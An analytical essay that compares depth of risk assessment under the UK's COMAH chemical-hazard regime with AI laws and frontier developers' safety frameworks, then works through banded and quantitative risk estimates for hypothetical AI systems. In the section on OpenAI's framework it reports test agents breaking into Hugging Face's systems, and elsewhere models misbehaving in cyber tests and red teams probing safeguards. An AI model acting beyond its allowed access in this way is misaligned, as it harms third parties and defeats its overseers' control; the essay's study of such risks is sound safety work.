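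Woodford-Phillips and Beedle (2019), in *Joining up the dots*, describe another way that reports gain excess material. Operators add text whenever the regulations or criteria change, and often repeat the same information in several chapters, then update only one copy. Many operators also began with a full QRA, in some cases at the planning stage, before the plant's design was finished. That QRA may rely on generic failure rates that do not reflect the equipment now on site, and the operator may lack the software or expertise to update it.

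Woodford-Phillips and Beedle suggest a simpler calculation in which the operator analyses one representative accident and multiplies its frequency by the number of similar items. If a leak from one pump would kill someone twice in a million years, and 15 similar pumps stand in the same area, the total is 30 times in a million years. The operator can see at once that the pumps deserve attention, which may be hard to tell from risk contours.

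The shortcut works only if the 15 pumps are alike. The operator has to check all of them against good practice, because a missing alarm on any one pump would make the multiplication wrong. Woodford-Phillips and Beedle give the example of a small methanol tank at a site with large stocks of other flammable liquids. Methanol fires give off less heat, so using a larger fire to represent the tank would distort the total. They would test the difference separately.

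Both pairs of consultants sell help with safety reports and would benefit if operators rewrote theirs, but their criticism of full QRA is consistent with HSE's guidance. An operator that keeps a full QRA only because it has always had one should ask whether the QRA still affects any decision.

### Thin reasoning

A long report can still leave out the reasoning an assessor needs. In *Key Elements of Risk Decisions in the Control of Major Accidents Hazards*, Andrew Rushton, who worked for HSE, found that many operators described their hazards but did not explain why the overall risk was tolerable or why they had decided against further measures (Rushton, 2003). When the authority challenged them, they often assumed that it wanted more numbers.

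Rushton thought that more detail was sometimes appropriate but was not usually the main remedy. In his view, a report should explain:

- how the operator looks for hazards and why it thinks the search is sufficient;
- how it estimates the frequency and consequences of accidents;
- how it decides that the overall risk is tolerable;
- how it finds and reviews possible improvements;
- why it has rejected those that were practicable.

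For example, operators often reported the safety integrity level that a tank's automatic safety system had achieved without saying why the tank needed that level. More detail about the electronics would not explain this. A short account of how often the tank might overfill, what that could cause, and how much the other safeguards help would probably be enough.

Rushton wanted some numbers, because words alone can hide disagreement. If an engineer calls an accident "unlikely", meaning once in 100 years, a manager who takes it to mean once in 100,000 years might reject a worthwhile safety measure. Rushton thought broad bands with stated limits were sufficient for most estimates, partly because the available methods are not accurate enough for finer ones.

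Suppose an operator estimates the frequency of a hose failure that kills one driver at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. It is considering a £500,000 remote unloading system that would last 25 years. At the upper end of the band, and with HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million for preventing a death, removing the risk completely for those 25 years would be worth about £4,100. The system would cost about 120 times that. The operator can justify rejecting it in one paragraph, and a more precise frequency within the band would not change the decision. If the ratio had been 12, the operator would have needed to examine the frequency more carefully.

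Rushton's position is stricter in two other respects. He thought that compliance with industry standards would be enough at relatively few upper-tier sites, and even there usually only for the risk to individuals on the site. He also applied HSE's limits to the total risk that one employer imposes on a person. If a worker's yearly risk of death is 8 in 10,000 from major accidents and 3 in 10,000 from falls, vehicles and other ordinary dangers, the total is just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, but a report that considered only major accidents would put the worker below it.

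The authority's practice seems to have moved in the direction Rushton wanted. According to Woodford-Phillips and Beedle, assessors increasingly ask operators to tell the "story" of each accident, including how it would develop, where people would be and how they would escape. Full QRAs usually omit this. Since 2015, assessors have also paid more attention to whether operators have learned from past incidents at their own sites and elsewhere.

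### The withdrawn circulars

HSE has withdrawn two of the clearest official accounts operators had of how much analysis is enough: circular 37, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, and circular 39, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. The competent authority still listed both as relevant guidance for inspectors in April 2016, so HSE presumably withdrew them after that. It is unclear why, and no single document has obviously replaced them.

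Much of the content of the two circulars is still available in other documents. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out the tolerability limits, and HSE's general ALARP guidance explains good practice and gross disproportion. The guide for highly flammable liquids defines the three depths of assessment and gives the factors that determine which one a site needs. HSE also still lists the competent authority's 2016 guidance on environmental accidents, which refers readers to both circulars.

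Circular 37's boundaries for screening societal risk and circular 39's gross disproportion factors are harder to replace. An operator can still use these figures to explain its own reasoning, but should not present them as current HSE policy. For example, a factor of 10 near the upper limit may still be sensible, but the operator should be ready to explain why it suits the site.

### The human harm guideline

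The document most likely to fill the gap is the guideline on major hazard human harm risk assessment from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum, a joint body of regulators and industry. Work on the guideline began in September 2021. Neilson (HSE) and Nicholls (RAS) gave the first half of 2026 as the planned publication date. Owens (2025), in *CATCH Major Hazards Network*, reports that a draft was open for comment until 27 February 2026. Publication then slipped to "later in 2026", according to RAS. In August 2026 ESR Technology, a consultancy that had helped test drafts at COMAH sites, still described the guideline as forthcoming.

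The guideline covers sites ranging from simple storage to complex chemical processing. Neilson and Nicholls divide the work into identifying accidents, analysing them, assessing the total risk and considering further measures. The operator must meet good practice before considering further measures, and can claim that its risks are ALARP only after carrying out every further measure that is required. Rushton likewise warned in 2003 that a plan for future improvements does not show that the necessary measures are in place.

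For frequency, the analyst chooses between four levels of detail: the unit operation, the equipment, the sub-assembly and the component. For a pump that transfers petrol, the analyst might use one failure rate for the whole transfer operation, or look separately at the pump, its sealing system or a single seal. The depth can therefore vary between accidents in the same report. After adding up the risks, the operator checks whether each accident's share of the total justifies the level chosen for it. An accident that contributes 60 per cent of the risk probably warrants more detailed analysis, while one that contributes 1 per cent can stay at the coarsest level.

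More detail does not help if it concerns the wrong kind of failure. Neilson and Nicholls are concerned about the growing use of simplified parts counts, in which analysts count items such as valves and flanges and apply leak rates from a database of offshore releases. They say that any analysis must represent the specific operation and the ways it can fail. A petrol tank can overflow while every valve and flange is intact, so even a very detailed parts count could miss an accident like the one that destroyed Buncefield.

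The guideline also asks operators to assess serious injury, not only death. This can change which accidents matter, because a fire that workers usually survive with severe burns adds little to a calculation of deaths. HSE's guide for assessors already treats an accident as major if it hospitalises one person off site, or six people on site, for at least 24 hours. But the tolerability limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* are for death, so operators will need to know how to judge a yearly risk of injury.

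The operator then adds up the risks from all its possible major accidents. It identifies the job on site with the highest cumulative risk and the most exposed location off site, and draws an FN curve for the whole site. If the total is too high, the operator considers whether the analysis was too coarse and whether any safety measures are missing. The order of these questions could matter, since an operator might keep refining its calculation when it ought to be improving the plant.

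Some operators had proposed dividing the highest individual risk by the number of shifts or teams, because no one person is always at work. Neilson and Nicholls report that the working group settled how to treat different kinds of division, but they do not say what it decided. Whether division is valid depends on what the original figure represents. Suppose someone who never left a control room would face a risk of death of 1.5 in 1,000 a year, and five teams share the work equally. Each worker is there about a fifth of the time, so dividing by five gives a reasonable individual risk of 3 in 10,000 a year if the danger is spread evenly across the shifts.

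Dividing by three, for the three shifts in a day, would give 5 in 10,000. That would be correct for someone who worked eight hours every day of the year. If the analyst had already allowed for working hours, dividing again would be wrong and could make a risk above the limit for workers look tolerable. Division also does not reduce the expected number of deaths, which stays at 1.5 per 1,000 years if one person is always in the control room, however many people share the job.

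## How AI laws and company frameworks set the depth of assessment

Laws and company policies on AI already require more assessment for some models than for others. They mainly cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They differ from COMAH in what triggers a deeper assessment, what a deeper assessment includes, and who decides that it is enough.

### Compute and revenue in the law

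The European Union's AI Act puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes these as two tiers, much like COMAH's.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also put a model in that tier for other reasons, including what it can do and how many people use it. Article 55 requires the provider of an upper-tier model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission says only a small number of providers have these duties.

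California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets a higher compute threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model. If its yearly revenue is also above $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be in the EU's upper tier but outside both state laws.

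These laws use training compute as a threshold, much as COMAH uses tonnage. A company can measure compute easily and estimate it before training starts. But compute is less closely tied to harm than tonnage is. A tonne of chlorine is equally toxic whoever owns it, while two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do, because developers keep finding ways to use compute more efficiently.

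COMAH has no revenue test, so the operator of an upper-tier site has to write a safety report however little it earns. The revenue test for AI developers spares small companies the cost of the heavier duties, but it does not measure hazard, and a small company could release a model as dangerous as a large company's.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe partly by its size, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. HSE's criterion for societal risk also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency. The Californian law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident and sets no minimum probability.

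### The EU code of practice

Providers of systemic-risk models can follow the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The experts who led the drafting describe the chapter as one way to comply with the Act, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

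Under the code, too, the degree of scrutiny, and particularly the level of detail in documents, should be proportionate to the systemic risk. A provider need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories commit to estimating both the likelihood and the severity of each systemic risk. This commitment is closer to the offshore rules than to COMAH.

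Like the offshore regime, the code does not require a numerical estimate of likelihood. Estimates can be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative, and a risk matrix is one accepted format. The three types match the depths in HSE's guide, but the provider chooses between them with much less help than HSE gives an operator.

The code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, unless the provider cannot find anyone suitably qualified or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the encyclopedia article, similarity depends on comparable results in benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and on other characteristics, such as the model's architecture. Companies usually know enough about these only for their own models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers also need not publish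 summaries for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

The exemption resembles the chemical operator's shortcut of analysing one pump to represent similar ones, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a provider releases a cheaper version of a model it has already assessed, and a hundred times as many people use it. The two versions could have identical benchmark scores, so a provider that looked only at those would miss the increase in how many people might misuse the model.

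The provider sends its safety framework and its report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and impose fines, but the provider does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. In California, the state can penalise a large developer that does not follow its own framework, but no state body has to accept the framework first. Both are closer to COMAH than to the offshore regime.

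### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

The laws leave much of the method to the companies. In May 2026 OpenAI published an explanation of how its safety practices align with SB 53 and the EU code, and said that its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Such frameworks set the depth of assessment mainly by capability, meaning the dangerous things a model can do.

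OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to it. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must also have safeguards during development.

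OpenAI's method for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold resembles HSE's screening. It begins with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have the capability. OpenAI can then commission "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, or laboratory studies. The company's Safety Advisory Group considers the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

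*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) objects that the framework did not describe the capability tests in detail and did not yet specify the response to a Critical model. The second gap became urgent in July 2026, when agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident and early evidence about a new model, Astra, as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

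OpenAI had added safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before outside release. This resembles COMAH's treatment of new sites, except that OpenAI conducts the reviews itself, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, and the company publishes risk reports that argue for a conclusion about the remaining risk. In a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". A chemical operator would recognise this as a qualitative assessment, although no agreed scale defines "very low". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds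 called critical capability levels, and the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached certain levels.

| | What triggers more depth | What the extra depth consists of | Who decides it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMAH | Quantity of dangerous substances, then hazard and remaining risk | More analysis of likelihood and of further measures | The competent authority |
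| EU AI Act and code | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | Model tests, risk estimates and external evaluation | The provider, subject to challenge by the Commission |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Training compute and revenue | A published framework and risk assessments | The developer |
| Company frameworks | Dangerous capabilities | Expert tests, stronger safeguards and evidence that they work | The company's leadership |

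### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it released Astra with a system card, which describes tests of the model and its safeguards.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. (A hardened system has extra defences against attack.) It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

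OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated tests and longer studies by experts. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the score overstated Astra's ability, because Astra might have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

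In the expert studies, OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but offered no ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The staff then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

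In its own tests, the outside firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This evidence does not clearly meet the definition's wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system in its own laboratory, and Irregular's results count somewhat against it. OpenAI still treated the threshold as crossed, which seems right for a screening test of this kind. Needless safeguards cost money and inconvenience users, but wrongly passing a dangerous model could leave it without protection. Another company with the same results might have read the definition more strictly.

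The biological assessment was more numerical. OpenAI used four tests for the High threshold, which concerns help that would let a novice create a known threat. It set the indicative threshold for three of the tests at about the 80th-percentile expert score, and for the tacit knowledge test at the experts' consensus score.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
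|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab methods (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two thresholds on its unadjusted scores and three if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI uses the higher figures because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may still be able to answer them. This is deliberately pessimistic, like HSE's assumption that a tank is full when it fails. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies with people might eventually change that conclusion.

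For the Critical biological threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, OpenAI used three new tests and one old one. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. HSE's limit for societal risk also rests on judgement, but ministers made that judgement rather than a company.

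OpenAI also built scenarios to check its safeguards, much as a COMAH operator picks a representative set of accidents. Its three cyber scenarios are self-spreading malicious code in widely used software, disruption of infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a major intrusion into the financial system. It also used three biology scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, but kept their details private.

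The numbers in this assessment measure how well the model performs and how often a safeguard works, not how often harm occurs. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber requests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In layers of protection analysis, this is roughly a probability of failure on demand of 0.085 for one safeguard, under deliberately difficult conditions. To estimate a yearly frequency of harm, an analyst would also need to know how often capable attackers try, how often the other safeguards stop them, and how often a successful attempt leads to serious damage. By HSE's definitions, the assessment quantifies capability in detail but treats likelihood qualitatively.

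SecureBio, a nonprofit organisation, examined Astra's biological abilities and found that its safeguarded version refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused. Four private firms tried to defeat the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how far people could follow the model's reasoning, but had limited time and could not complete all its tests. OpenAI's leadership, rather than any of these outside bodies, decided whether Astra was safe enough, after the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. The decision was based partly on a safeguards report that the public can see only in summary.

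The same framework led to lighter treatment for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI rated both High in cybersecurity and biology and gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological capability. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

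Anthropic reached that conclusion largely by comparison. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, which it had already assessed, and gave Opus 5 the same protections as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The cyber assessment was more numerical. Anthropic ran five sets of tests, and the UK's AISI ran further tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

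The company has used the same reasoning for other models. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not reach the threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. The main finding of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 was that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such comparisons are a sensible way to save work and are close to the EU code's exemption for similarly safe models.

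These comparisons are only as reliable as the assessment of the reference model. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The same doubt applies to Opus 5, however carefully Anthropic compared the two models. An HSE assessor who found a site this close to a boundary would expect the operator to refine the estimate before using it to justify the next plant.

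Outside reviewers have made similar requests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined Anthropic's judgement on a later model, Mythos 5.1, and found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. The reviewers encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants, and conduct independent risk assessments.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to reveal any difference. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts the comparison with Mythos, provided that a lower price and higher speed do not change the answer. He complains that Opus 5 has saturated the tests of its ability to work autonomously, so Anthropic is relying on "vibes". For Mythos 5, there was at least some outside evidence on a related question. The research organisation METR tested the model's ability to automate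 AI research, and its results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model was well below the company's engineers.

Anthropic revises its assessments when something goes wrong, as a COMAH operator must after a major accident. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to an August 2026 risk report and to its "increased uncertainty" after incidents in which models misbehaved during cyber tests.

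### Capability as a measure of hazard

Supporters of capability thresholds can point out that COMAH also starts with a simple measure of hazard, the tonnage on site. A developer can test a model's capabilities before release, without yet knowing who will use it or how. If a model cannot help anyone design a virus, the developer need not estimate how often people will ask it to, just as a site operator need not study off-site deaths in detail for a fire that cannot reach the site boundary. Developers also have very few serious accidents from which to calculate frequencies, so a threshold based on likelihood might rely mostly on guesses.

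The main objection is that COMAH uses tonnage only as a starting point. HSE then considers the people nearby, while capability thresholds leave out this kind of exposure. In late September OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. An agent that works all day with access to someone's accounts has more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot that answers a question and stops, even though the model's capability level is the same in both uses.

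Companies consider exposure when they choose safeguards. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and under its framework it assesses the likelihood of severe harm in a particular deployment. The EU can consider the number of users when it designates a model. But exposure has less influence on how deeply a company studies a model, so a model with modest capabilities used by hundreds of millions of people could receive little analysis.

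Another problem is that thresholds apply to one model at a time, whereas HSE's limits apply to a person's total risk from a site. If five companies each release a model just below their own top threshold, the combined risk could exceed the risk from a single model just above its threshold, and none of the frameworks covers that combined risk.

A model that crosses a capability threshold needs deeper assessment. If a model falls just short, the developer still has to consider how many people will use it, what it can access, and how well the tests measured its capabilities before ending the assessment.

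Thresholds would also be more useful if they meant the same thing at every company, but nobody can currently say whether OpenAI's Critical corresponds to Anthropic's CB-2 or to any level at Google DeepMind. OpenAI has proposed common limits, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores,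 but outsiders cannot check them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

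## Applying the three depths to AI systems of differing capability

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when a model needs more assessment, but not to decide how much of that assessment should be argument and how much calculation. Researchers have borrowed several methods that could help from older high-hazard industries, but few of these methods vary the depth of assessment with the size of the hazard.

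### What researchers have proposed

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the conditions under which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence. In the paper's sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million a year. A developer has to show both that it followed its own safety framework and why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

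Drawing on earlier work by Clymer and others, they list four kinds of argument:

- **Inability**: the model is too weak to cause serious harm, even if it tries.
- **Control**: measures around the model prevent it from causing serious harm.
- **Trustworthiness**: the model reliably does not cause serious harm, although it could.
- **Deference**: other AI systems have verified that the model will not cause serious harm.

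The kind of argument a developer needs changes with the model's capability, because a developer can argue that a weak model is unable to cause harm but needs a different argument for a dangerous one. Buhl and colleagues also expect safety cases to become more numerical as methods improve, but they do not tie this to how hazardous a particular model is.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through one example in detail, at a single depth. A hypothetical developer asks a red team, people playing the attacker, to try to get past its safeguards. The developer then enters the effort they needed into a numerical model that estimates how much the safeguards discourage misuse.

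*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) comes closest to a graded scheme. It proposes using training compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for stronger safeguards. Risk estimates would help companies set the capability thresholds, and an estimate above a limit might lead to another round of detailed tests. The paper explains that risk scales can be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative, but does not match the three types to different systems.

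Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues use one depth of assessment throughout *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They place likelihood and severity in bands that each span about a factor of ten, because AI has too little history to support exact probabilities. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question", so they cover many dangers roughly instead of a few precisely.

The most quantitative method comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and is set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The analyst starts with the risk from people who do not use AI, then asks experts how a model with given test results would change it. The method grew out of a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which experts estimated probabilities from a model's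 results on a set of hacking exercises. The analyst splits an attack into smaller steps until an expert can estimate each one, so the level of detail depends on what experts can judge, and a more dangerous model does not automatically get a finer analysis.

None of these proposals takes weak and strong models through the same sequence and stops at a different depth for each. The three cases below do so by analogy with COMAH, using invented systems and baseline risks.

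### A model that summarises repair calls

A housing association uses a small language model to summarise tenants' phone calls and suggest how urgent each repair is. A member of staff reads the summary and books the work.

As at a chemical site, the assessor first works out the worst accident that could happen. Somebody might use the model to plan an attack, or the model might make an error that kills a family, such as recording a reported smell of gas as a faulty cooker.

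The assessor can address the attack with an inability argument. This requires testing the model with its refusals switched off and with skilled users writing the prompts. Even then, the tests show only the minimum the model can do, because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, a failed attempt to demonstrate an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. The argument is therefore convincing only if the model scores far below the level that would make it dangerous. If it scores 3 per cent on a test where a dangerous model would score 50, better prompting is unlikely to close the gap. If it scores 45 per cent, the assessor cannot be confident of that.

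The margin must also allow for improvements after release. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, as well as a limited amount of further training. The developer must write a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance.

For the failure at work, the association can turn to good practice, though AI standards may not help much. Wisakanto and colleagues say that the best-known ones, including ISO/IEC 42001, mostly concern an organisation's processes and controls. A company could follow one and still have no rule for a call about gas. Existing practice for people who answer repair calls is a better source. If staff already transfer every mention of gas, smoke or carbon monoxide to an emergency line, the association should keep that rule and apply it before the model produces its summary.

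The association should then ask what more it could do. It could add a simple word search that does not depend on the model, and have staff listen to a sample of calls. Both are cheap, and the assessment can stop there.

The depth of assessment should depend on the use as well as the model, so the same model might need a much deeper assessment elsewhere. Suppose it misses one urgent call in 1,000. An association with 200 urgent calls a year would have one miss every five years, but an emergency service with 2 million would have 2,000 a year. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of AI safety cases, treats the most capable models as safety-critical in some of the settings where people use them.

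### A model near a biological threshold

The second model scores close to its developer's limits on biology tests, so the developer can no longer safely argue that the model is unable to cause serious harm. The developer writes down several scenarios and places each in a risk band, as a chemical operator would with a risk matrix. In one scenario, a person without laboratory training uses the model to help make a dangerous virus.

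*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. From June to August 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

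Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). There is no sign here that AI helped, but this is weak evidence that it made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

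They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. This analysis suggests that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because video shows hands-on work better than text does.

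To use the interval, the developer needs a baseline. Suppose that without AI, novices would carry out 10 attacks per million years that each kill at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that laboratory skill is the main obstacle, so that the frequency of attacks rises in proportion to success on a typical task. The middle row of the table uses this baseline, and the other rows show the results if the true baseline is ten times lower or higher. The last column uses the example limit from Buhl and colleagues, which allows a model to add 0.1 such attacks per million years.

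| Attacks per million years without AI | Total if uplift is 0.74 | Total if uplift is 1.42 | Total if uplift is 2.62 | Share of added risk that safeguards must stop, at 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.42 | 2.62 | 94% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 14.2 | 26.2 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 74 | 142 | 262 | 99.94% |

Within a row, the highest total is about 3.5 times the lowest, which is roughly half the width of a tenfold band on a log scale. Across the table, the totals range from 0.74 to 262, a factor of about 350, and fall in four bands. Most of that spread comes from the baseline. A larger trial would narrow the range within each row but not the differences between rows.

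The developer may also be the wrong party to estimate the baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about who might attack and how capable those attackers are. A chemical operator, by contrast, has most of the information it needs about its own tanks.

At the bottom of the interval, an uplift of 0.74 would mean that AI makes novices less successful, so the added risk would be negative. Tenfold bands cannot represent a negative value, so it is sensible to choose the band from the upper end of the interval.

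The real increase could exceed even the upper end. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and newer ones are more capable. It left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it could not show whether AI leads more people to try. If three times as many people tried and each was 2.62 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes would be nearly eight times the baseline. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A cautious developer would place the scenario one band above the baseline, and higher if its own tests showed that the new model was much stronger than those in the trial.

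The trial also shows how multiplying steps can mislead. An analyst who treated the three core tasks as independent might cube the figures for a typical task and get an uplift of 2.9, with a range from 0.4 to 18. Hong and colleagues estimated the uplift for the whole sequence directly at 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Fuel companies made similar errors in their studies of tank overfilling, though their multiplication usually made the risk look too small.

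The banded assessment can support a decision even though its bands are wide. If the uplift were 1.42, the developer would exceed the example limit with any of the three baselines by releasing the model without safeguards, so it needs safeguards. The bands cannot show whether those safeguards must stop 94 per cent of the added risk or 99.94 per cent.

### A model past a cyber threshold

The third model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. Its developer has to decide who may use it and which safeguards to add. The developer needs to compare several expensive options, so it has reason to calculate the risks.

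In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues divide the risk from misuse into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Here are some invented figures for criminal groups that attack medium-sized companies.

| Factor | Without AI | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
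| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million | 1.5 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $180 million | 9 |

Each factor at most doubles, but together they multiply the damage by nine. A developer that measured only how often the model helped an attack succeed would miss most of the increase.

Suppose each figure in the "with the model" column could be wrong by a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and on the usual statistical assumptions the total is uncertain by a factor of nine either way, from $20 million (equal to the damage without AI) to about $1.6 billion. If all four errors go in the same direction, the range is from about $2 million to nearly $15 billion.

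The errors are probably related, because more criminals will attack if attacks are more likely to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet include this link. They also expect it to underestimate the total when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, and advise analysts to model those attacks separately.

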